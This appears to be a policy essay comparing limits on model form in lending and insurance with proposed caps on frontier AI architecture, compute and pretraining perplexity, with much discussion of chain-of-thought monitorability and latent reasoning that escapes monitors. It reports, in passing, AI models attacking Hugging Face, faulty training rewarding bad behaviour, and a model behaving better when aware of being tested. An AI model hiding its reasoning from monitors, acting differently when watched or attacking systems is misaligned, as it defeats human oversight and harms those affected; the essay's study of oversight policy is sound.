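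Complex models also create more opportunities for data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistyped each one 1% of the time, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that a three-rule model based on age, sex and past offences was as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

The argument about accuracy applies to data that people have already organised into meaningful variables. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared methods on the FICO contest data. An interpretable additive model had an AUC of 0.806, logistic regression 0.801 and boosted trees 0.789, though results varied by about 0.025 between test samples. They suggest that when outcomes are partly random, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In *Leo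 Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) adds an older case from Fair Isaac, where a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

In the 2018 paper, Rudin considers banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require firms that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The ban would stop applying if complex models became more accurate, but someone would have to decide how close counts as equal, which Upstart and its monitor disagreed about. The reporting duty avoids that decision and would give regulators the figure they need to compare limiting model form with auditing.

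### Where the two sides disagree

If Rudin is right about accuracy, the Blattner condition will often favour simple models too. When a simple model can reproduce the regulator's ideal, the right side of the inequality is close to zero, and an audit can hardly do better. The disagreement is therefore largely factual, and the two sides have tested different simple models. Rudin regards plain linear models as too simple. Her examples of interpretable models are additive models with a curve for each variable and small, carefully optimised decision trees.

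The five-variable regression was weak even compared with ordinary scorecards. A linear regression on all 518 variables had a squared error of 0.0959, close to the boosted model's 0.0934. So with the lender's choice of weights, about 85% of the five-variable model's extra error relative to the boosted model came from dropping variables, and 15% came from the linear form. A logistic regression on a commercial credit score alone had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model under the targeted audit. Blattner and colleagues report a similar pattern when the simple models and explanations have ten or twenty variables, but they did not test a modern additive model.

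Rudin's evidence has the opposite weakness, because the FICO inputs were already summaries of credit files. Boosting did better in FinRegLab's test on fuller bureau records, and Revolut's much larger gains came from raw transactions rather than the organised variables Rudin has in mind. A good additive model probably loses little accuracy on a conventional credit file, but the case for allowing complexity is much stronger for raw transactions.

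Auditing complex models and limiting model form also serve applicants differently. An audit that closes the approval gap protects minority applicants as a group, but it does not explain to an individual applicant why the lender refused her. A readable model can show her the reason, although the lender's simple model in the test still had an approval gap of 1.8 points.

### When the audit's assumptions fail

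The mathematical model assumes that the regulator knows how the data behave and where its aims differ from the lender's. In the credit-line example, auditing the wrong variable was worse than requiring a simple model. The lending test is more encouraging, because the general tool removed most of the approval gap without being designed for it. A regulator with only a rough idea of the problem may still do fairly well.

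The regulator's aims can also change. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, after the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In October, two organisations filed a lawsuit against the CFPB's changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A federal audit aimed at racial gaps would have lost its purpose within months. State officials and courts with other concerns could still read a simple model, though a government that drops an audit can also repeal a limit on form.

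Accuracy is less of a problem than Rudin's criticism suggests if the regulator can run the lender's model on representative data. The regression then correctly summarises the model's average behaviour, though it would explain individual refusals poorly. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that explanations below a certain complexity must exceed a certain error. A rule that required short and perfectly faithful explanations of every model could therefore be impossible to obey. The audit policy doesn't require such explanations. Its weakness is that an accurate summary can omit the part that matters, as the audit of late payments did.

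The assumption about the firm's behaviour is the most fragile. A lender that cares only about squared error minimises the sum of an inspected part and an uninspected part, so a constraint on one gives it no reason to change the other. But lenders also care about whom they approve. Suppose an audit requires people with low card limits to have the same average score as everyone else. A lender that wanted fewer such customers could lower some of their scores from 87 to 84 and raise an equal number from 95 to 98. The average would stay the same, but the lender would now refuse the people whose scores fell to 84. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results for yes-or-no decisions but do not prove it.

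Complex models give a firm more room to manipulate an audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) proves that if a firm can adapt to the audit and its model can fit any data, no method of choosing test cases beats random sampling. A scorecard for 20 yes-or-no facts has 21 unknown numbers (a weight for each fact and a base score), so an auditor can reveal all of it with 21 well-chosen test applicants. The auditor would need about a million to reveal a model that can give any score to any combination of those facts.

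Random sampling still works for simple questions. With 2,500 applicants from each group and an approval rate of about 80%, an auditor can measure the gap in approval rates to within about 2.2 percentage points. That is enough to detect the unregulated gap of 4.5 points but not a gap of 0.9 points. The sample also provides no information about the model the firm will use next month.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) points out that updates are a serious problem because a full audit can take several months. An earlier method required the firm to keep its answers to the audited cases unchanged, which in practice froze the model. Ajarra and Basu instead have the firm declare the range of models it may adopt next, and the auditor looks for models in that range with the same gap between groups. How much data the auditor needs depends on how complex the range is. An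 audit that must stay valid after updates may therefore need its own limit on model form.

### Four conditions for a limit on form

A limit on model form is more likely to last if firms lose little by following it. Sensible monotonicity constraints reduce AUC by less than 1% on average, so a lender gains little by avoiding them. California's wildfire rule could cost insurers far more, which probably contributed to their retreat. The loss also has to stay small as technology improves, which is doubtful for a rule that confines lenders to logistic regression on conventional data.

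The regulator must be able to verify the form from the finished model. Anyone with a car insurer's prices and customer numbers can calculate California's factor weights, whereas Earnest's settlement requires "interpretable" models without defining the word. The rule must also test for what the regulator cares about. California's averaging rule was easy to check but easy to satisfy with trivial factors. A rule requiring logistic regression would have the same weakness, because a complex model can supply the regression's inputs.

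Limiting model form works better when few firms or valuable uses fall outside the rule. Classic FICO lasted because lenders needed it to sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A limit that covered only the models that decide applications would be weaker, since a lender could still use a complex model to choose whom to invite to apply. Some exemptions are harmless, such as one for detecting card fraud, if the regulator can tell a fraud model from a credit model.

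Finally, the regulator needs the authority and expertise to change the rule when better models appear or firms find a gap in it. California took ten years to close its averaging loophole, and FHFA has still not retired Classic FICO. This condition can conflict with the need for verification, because a named product is the easiest form to verify but is hard to replace once other firms' systems depend on it.

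## Would limits on the architecture of frontier AI hold?

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have enacted a rule on how developers may build frontier AI. The main proposals for such limits were:

| Proposal | What developers would avoid | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning in readable text | Models that reason at length in internal numbers | Research advice and voluntary industry guidance |
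| Build "Scientist AI" | Models that pursue goals by acting in the world | Research proposal |
| Close the "gates" to AGI | Systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | Policy proposal; one bill in Congress has a similar aim |

American lawmakers have mostly considered measures other than limits on architecture. A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models and give AI firms a duty of care (Stan, 2026). Senators have also proposed disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026). In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and independent audits, but not for limits on architecture (ARI, 2026).

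The EU comes closest to an official duty to report how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI file these reports with the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Signing the code is voluntary.

### Reasoning in text and in internal states

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, advise developers to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, and to consider the result before adopting a new architecture. Many of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Their advice rests on how a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, produces text:

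1. The model turns the text so far into lists of numbers, one for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. It processes the lists in a fixed series of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, so information moves only upwards.
3. The top layer produces the next token. The model adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as written text. Suppose each layer could do one step of a calculation. A model with 60 layers could do 60 steps before writing anything, so a 300-step calculation would take five passes through the layers and leave at least four intermediate results in the text. This text is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. People can usually read it because models learn language from human writing.

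Developers use other AI models to check traces for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that even a weak monitor does better when it can read the trace. Traces also help after an incident. A policy researcher quoted in Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) said traces were one of the only ways to work out how OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

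Some designs let a model reason more without writing its steps down. A looped model runs the same layers several times before producing a token, so five loops through 60 layers could finish the 300 steps before the model writes anything. A latent-reasoning model feeds the top layer's numbers back to the bottom layer, for as many rounds as the developer allows. Researchers often call this unwritten reasoning "neuralese".

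### How a rule might define the difference

A ban on loops would be easy to write but would target the wrong thing, since 60 layers run twice can be about as deep as 120 ordinary layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure that applies whatever the design is called. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each needing the result of the one before, between two points that people can read. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds (two pairs, then their sums) and adding 4,096 takes 12.

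Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adapted the measure and give an approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of each token's list of numbers, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. It grows quickly if the model can continue without writing:

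| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, however much it writes | 4,920 |
| The same layers, looped four times | 19,680 |
| 1,000 rounds of latent reasoning | 4,920,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open-source models with written reasoning. A cap of 40,000 would permit all of those models and the looped model in the table, but it would limit the latent-reasoning model to eight rounds.

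A model's measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google model that writes a rough draft and refines it in up to 48 steps. The model's depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate drafts count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't.

Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety group Redwood Research, try to settle this with criteria that a regulator could apply before training begins. Text counts as readable only if the developer first trained the model to imitate human material at that point, added no new kinds of output, and did not turn the text into a code for some other type of data. But the definition deliberately still counts text as readable if later training garbles it, because nobody can predict garbling from the design. A depth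 cap would thus make a model write down long reasoning without ensuring that anyone could understand it.

### What happened with Astra

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* advised developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, "all else equal". On 1 September The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new model from OpenAI, a founding member of the forum, used a technique that improved performance but revealed less of the model's reasoning. The technique was looping, also known as recurrent depth. It offered OpenAI a cheaper model, so the brief's "all else equal" condition was not met.

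Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to have crossed "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying and extending the technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 advice, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's evidence that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

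That comparison is consistent with a large increase in depth from OpenAI's previous model. Suppose GPT-4 had a depth of 10,000, the previous model 7,000 and Astra 19,000. Astra would be within a factor of two of GPT-4 but 2.7 times as deep as the model it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold increase possible. They also note that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, though the cause is unclear.

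### A depth cap under the four conditions

Judging by the financial rules, a limit on form lasts longer when firms lose little by obeying it, regulators can verify it, few important uses escape it and someone can revise it. A depth cap does fairly well on the first condition, at least for now. There are few public measurements of how much frontier developers give up by keeping reasoning readable, although Kahn reports that looping can make models considerably more efficient. If Pachocki's figure is right, OpenAI achieved its gain without exceeding twice GPT-4's depth. A cap at several times that depth would not have held the company back so far, whereas a ban on looping would have denied it the whole gain.

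Limits on AI architecture would be harder to verify than limits on car insurers' models, because anyone can recalculate a California insurer's factor weights from its filing, but closed AI developers keep their architectures secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have outside evaluators verify a developer's depth figures, if necessary by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false figures. Developers would publish depth as a multiple of an open model's, to avoid revealing the design. This could work for disclosure, but a regulator that wanted to block a model would probably need to see the design.

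The Redwood proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Prototypes matter because developers can use them for research, much as insurers can use boosting to improve a GLM. A national rule would still not cover foreign developers. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, already has an unusually high depth for its number of layers.

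A regulator would also have to keep correcting the definition. Under it, another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has a high depth because it performs a long series of trivial calculations. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure. A regulator without the staff to fix such errors would either penalise harmless designs or grant exemptions it could not assess.

### Reasoning traces and reason codes

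A reasoning trace resembles the reason codes on a credit refusal, since both are short verbal accounts of a result computed from numbers. Either can satisfy a rule without showing what drove the result. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) helps explain why by distinguishing the steps a model took from what influenced its answer.

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to approve a loan. In its written reasoning, the model adds up the applicant's debts, compares the repayments with her income and recommends refusal. The model may have needed these written steps to do the arithmetic. But her occupation may also have influenced the recommendation, and taking it into account requires so little calculation that the model need not write it down. The written reasoning would then be an accurate record of the steps but omit a principal reason for the refusal,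 as a credit notice can when it lists four real factors and omits a more important one.

The bank could test for this without using the trace, as it would with a credit model, by changing the occupation and running the model again. Because a language model's answers vary, the bank would need many runs. If the model refused her in 70 of 100 runs with her real occupation and 40 of 100 with another, the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors, far more than chance would explain.

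Longer traces are not necessarily more informative either. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in two models across eight tasks. Changes in how well a monitor could follow the models had no significant correlation with changes in trace length. A rule requiring a minimum trace length would therefore be a poor way to ensure monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead has a language model score traces for legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

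Traces have one advantage over reason codes, which a lender usually calculates after the decision. A model that needs to write out its working uses the trace to reach its answer. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for traces that look good can weaken this link between trace and answer. For a similar reason, the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend that developers publish their models' internal traces. The purpose of the credit rule is to show customers the reasons for a decision, and a similar duty for AI could make traces less truthful.

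Outsiders often see something further removed from the computation than the reasoning trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its reasoning models' traces instead of the originals, and that some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. A summary has the same weakness as the reasons that Earnest, a student lender, generated with a separate model. Developers also disclose little about how well their own monitoring works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes four indicators and finds that none of the three developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported all four.

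### AI that answers but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. It would build theories that explain the world and use them to answer questions, estimating how uncertain each answer is. To keep goals from emerging, the developer would fix a training objective that does not depend on the system's effects on the world, or restrict the system to hypothetical questions. Bengio and colleagues would use it to speed up science, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help develop more capable AI safely.

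Making Scientist AI compulsory would be costly for developers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that people increasingly deploy AI as agents that carry out long tasks. A developer whose AI could only answer questions would lose much of that business. The loss is hard to estimate because there is little public data on how a Scientist AI would compare with an agent on the same work.

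The rule would also have to cover the software around the model, which customers can write themselves. Suppose a Scientist AI only estimates which of ten emails is most likely to win a contract, and a short program sends the top one, reads the reply and queries the model again. The combination pursues a goal, although the model only answers questions. Insurance regulators met the same problem when insurers fed complex scores into simple GLMs.

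Using a Scientist AI to check agents avoids most of these difficulties. A regulator could require such a check before an agent took certain actions, without banning agents, much as banks must have someone other than the developer validate a model. The requirement would work only if the checker could recognise a harmful plan.

### Closing the gates to AGI

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) argues that humanity should not build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence for now. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The essay's website describes AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions can be general and intelligent without much autonomy. Aguirre would allow many systems like these,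 provided they remain human tools (chapter "Engineering the future").

The proposal targets the combination that causes the most concern, but it would be hard to enforce as a limit on architecture. All three properties are matters of degree, and a customer can make a chatbot more autonomous by connecting it to email and a bank account, without changing the model. Developers would also have to give up a great deal, because the leading companies are trying to build this combination. Aguirre would rely partly on caps on computing power, which limit capability and are easier to measure.

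The closest bill in Congress also targets capability. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Such a department could build the necessary expertise, but a permanent ban would leave it less room to change the rule.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The opening post of an online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, suggests that companies should use a model internally only if it cannot complete difficult sabotage tests without a monitor noticing. This resembles auditing a lender's complex model instead of restricting its form. A company whose model evaded the monitor could improve the monitor or go back to a more readable design.

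The strongest argument for an architecture rule is that by the time a company tests a model, it has already paid for it and wants to use it, so staff will argue over whether the tests were fair. The evidence may also come too late. Suppose the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning doubles every year, and a new architecture makes it double every six months. After three months, the new design can handle tasks only 19% longer than the old one could, a difference a company could easily dismiss. After two years, it can handle tasks four times as long, and the company's products and later models may depend on it. Mortgage lenders' reliance on Classic FICO shows how hard such dependence is to reverse.

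An early rule would also remove the competitive disadvantage of being the only company to limit its architecture. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) adds the legal argument that companies should not gain capability by making their AI harder for others to scrutinise.

The best argument against an architecture rule is that monitoring could get worse even if developers obeyed it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that visible reasoning and other supports for monitoring are weakening, in some cases faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, up from six minutes for earlier models. Kahn reports that Pachocki also thinks monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated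 to changes in architecture. A depth cap would not address those reasons.

A rule could also protect the wrong method. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can train models to produce more informative traces, though it is unclear how well the improvement survives further training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a firm commitment to today's form of reasoning might block better safety techniques. The burden of complying could also grow, as it did for lenders when models learned to use raw transactions. A cap that places no burden on developers in 2026 could become the industry's most burdensome rule if latent reasoning becomes much more capable than written reasoning.

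The case for acting early is stronger for a high cap on depth than for a ban on loops or agents. Developers would probably obey a cap that none of their current products exceeds, and it would rule out the designs that could make written reasoning unnecessary. The cap would not replace tests of whether people can still understand the written reasoning. Unlike the mortgage-score requirement, the Frontier Model Forum's guidance includes a condition for ending it. Developers should prefer written reasoning only "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight", although someone would have to decide when that had happened.

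## Would limits on the capability of frontier AI hold?

Governments already use a rough measure of capability, the amount of computation that goes into training a model, to decide which AI developers have extra legal duties. Developers may exceed these thresholds if they comply with the duties. A cap would forbid more capable models, either permanently or until developers met some condition. By early December 2026, caps apparently existed only as proposals:

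| Rule or proposal | Measure | Consequence of exceeding it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | Testing, security and reporting duties | Law |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 training operations | Transparency and reporting duties | Law |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 training operations | Prohibited | Proposal |
| OpenAI's "common limits" | Perplexity, with no level set | Developers wait for a safety milestone | Proposal |

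Developers have much more reason to avoid or manipulate a cap than a threshold, because a cap makes them give up a better model, while a threshold only requires some compliance work.

### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate for a transformer is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

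The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act let the Commission enforce them from August 2026.

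California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers whose models exceed it must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

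Compute appealed to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because larger training runs used to produce more capable models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier AI laws relied on that link just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that reasoning training can improve a model by a different amount per operation than earlier training stages do.

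The link now looks weaker still. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and said that a 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June, although McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most rivals.

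This problem is fixable for a duty threshold. California's legislature can lower the number, and a developer whose model falls below it in the meantime avoids only some reporting. If the same number were a cap, developers could keep building more capable models without reaching it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier with no single training run above 10^26, according to 机器之心. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments and for generating training data, which a limit on single runs may not count.

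### A treaty cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal only if monitored. Countries would also monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make compliance harder to verify.

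This cap of 10^24 operations is far below current practice, since DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it threefold in 2024. The limit on clusters is low because a few hundred chips can reach the cap within months. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. At that rate, 16 chips would need five years to reach 10^24, but 325 could do it in 90 days and would be much easier to hide than the 32,500 needed to reach 10^26 in the same time.

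The restriction on research is necessary because algorithms keep improving. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in just over four years, and the treaty would then permit it. But researchers can test many ideas on a few chips, so this restriction would be much harder to enforce than the one on training runs.

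After McCandlish's disclosure, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) worried that unmonitored clusters might already be enough to train dangerous models, or might soon be. A reply pointed out that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have taken more than 10^26. Either way, MIRI's cap of 10^24 leaves a wider margin than the legal thresholds do.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

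Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure closer to capability than compute. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and perplexity measures how well it does so on text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ(i) ln p(i)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p(i) is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. If the average loss is 0.693 nats per token, perplexity is e^0.693, or about 2. On average, the model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

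OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own private code. The loss was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November, or perplexities of 2.14 and 2.08, assuming natural logarithms. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The example above falls within that range.

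Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Perplexity is attractive partly because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems, writing code and carrying out other tasks. Developers would therefore know that a model had reached the limit before they taught it to act on its abilities.

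In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, endorsed evolving limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

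Setting the level is difficult because nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki admits not knowing what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70. There may also be little time to decide. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after February 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take OpenAI almost a year and a half at the earlier rate but about two and a half months at the recent one.

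The recent rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the change mainly to OpenAI resuming larger pretraining runs after a two-year stall and applying two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this, since they show that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If most of the change was a one-off catch-up, developers have longer to agree on a limit than METR's trend line implies.

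### Anthropic's reply

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The best documented is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reproduces the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

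| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively.

Kaplan also argued that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, because customers do not buy a model for its loss. They could change how the training run ends, add other objectives or switch to a method that does not predict the next token. As a crude example, a developer could multiply each probability the model assigns by 0.97 and spread the remainder over nonsense tokens. This small change would raise the loss by 0.030, slightly more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and its unreleased successor,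 and the developer could reverse it whenever it wanted to use the model.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an even simpler example. A model that never outputs the letter Z can still be very capable, but it has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z. Auditors would notice that, but they would have more trouble with a developer that changed its training objective for plausible technical reasons, since it may be unclear whether the change counts as gaming.

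Honest developers would also struggle to compare their figures. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 105 nats on the same passage. If one splits it into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.525, although they predict the passage equally well. Comparison is still a smaller problem than gaming, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference, and an independent body could test every model on the same private text.

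Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one can reward bad behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking faulty environments to some recent incidents. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour also fell as the pretrained model became stronger, from a score of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2.

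This evidence is thin. It compares only four models, and Kaplan acknowledged that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger pretraining also increases what a model can do without written reasoning, which is the danger OpenAI wants to limit. Kaplan replied that the models that monitor AI would improve too. The data do not yet show which risk is greater, but they support Kaplan's narrower point that a cap on pretraining alone would change how developers pursue capability.

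*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. It covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a given perplexity, their capability rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If frontier developers behaved the same way, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range of a 25% to 65% reduction. The reduction could be smaller in practice, because developers would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

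Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of development work. A capability score is harder to manipulate than loss because a developer that wants a lower score must weaken its product or cheat on the test. That protection is weaker for models that a developer keeps for its own use, since no customer would notice if a model's real ability differed from its test result.

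### Chips redesigned to fit a limit

The US government has already tried to limit AI capability with numerical thresholds, though for chips rather than models. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export to China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 (312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers) and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

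Nvidia announced the A800 a month later. It had the same processing score as the A100 but a link speed of 400, so it needed no licence. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100:

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Required | Required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not required | Required |
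| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Required | Required |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not required | Not required |

The H800's processing score was more than three times the level that the rule treated as dangerous. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3 in about two months, according to its technical report. The H800's slower links made it harder for Chinese buyers to train one model on many chips, but DeepSeek's engineers reduced this difficulty by redesigning how the chips shared their work.

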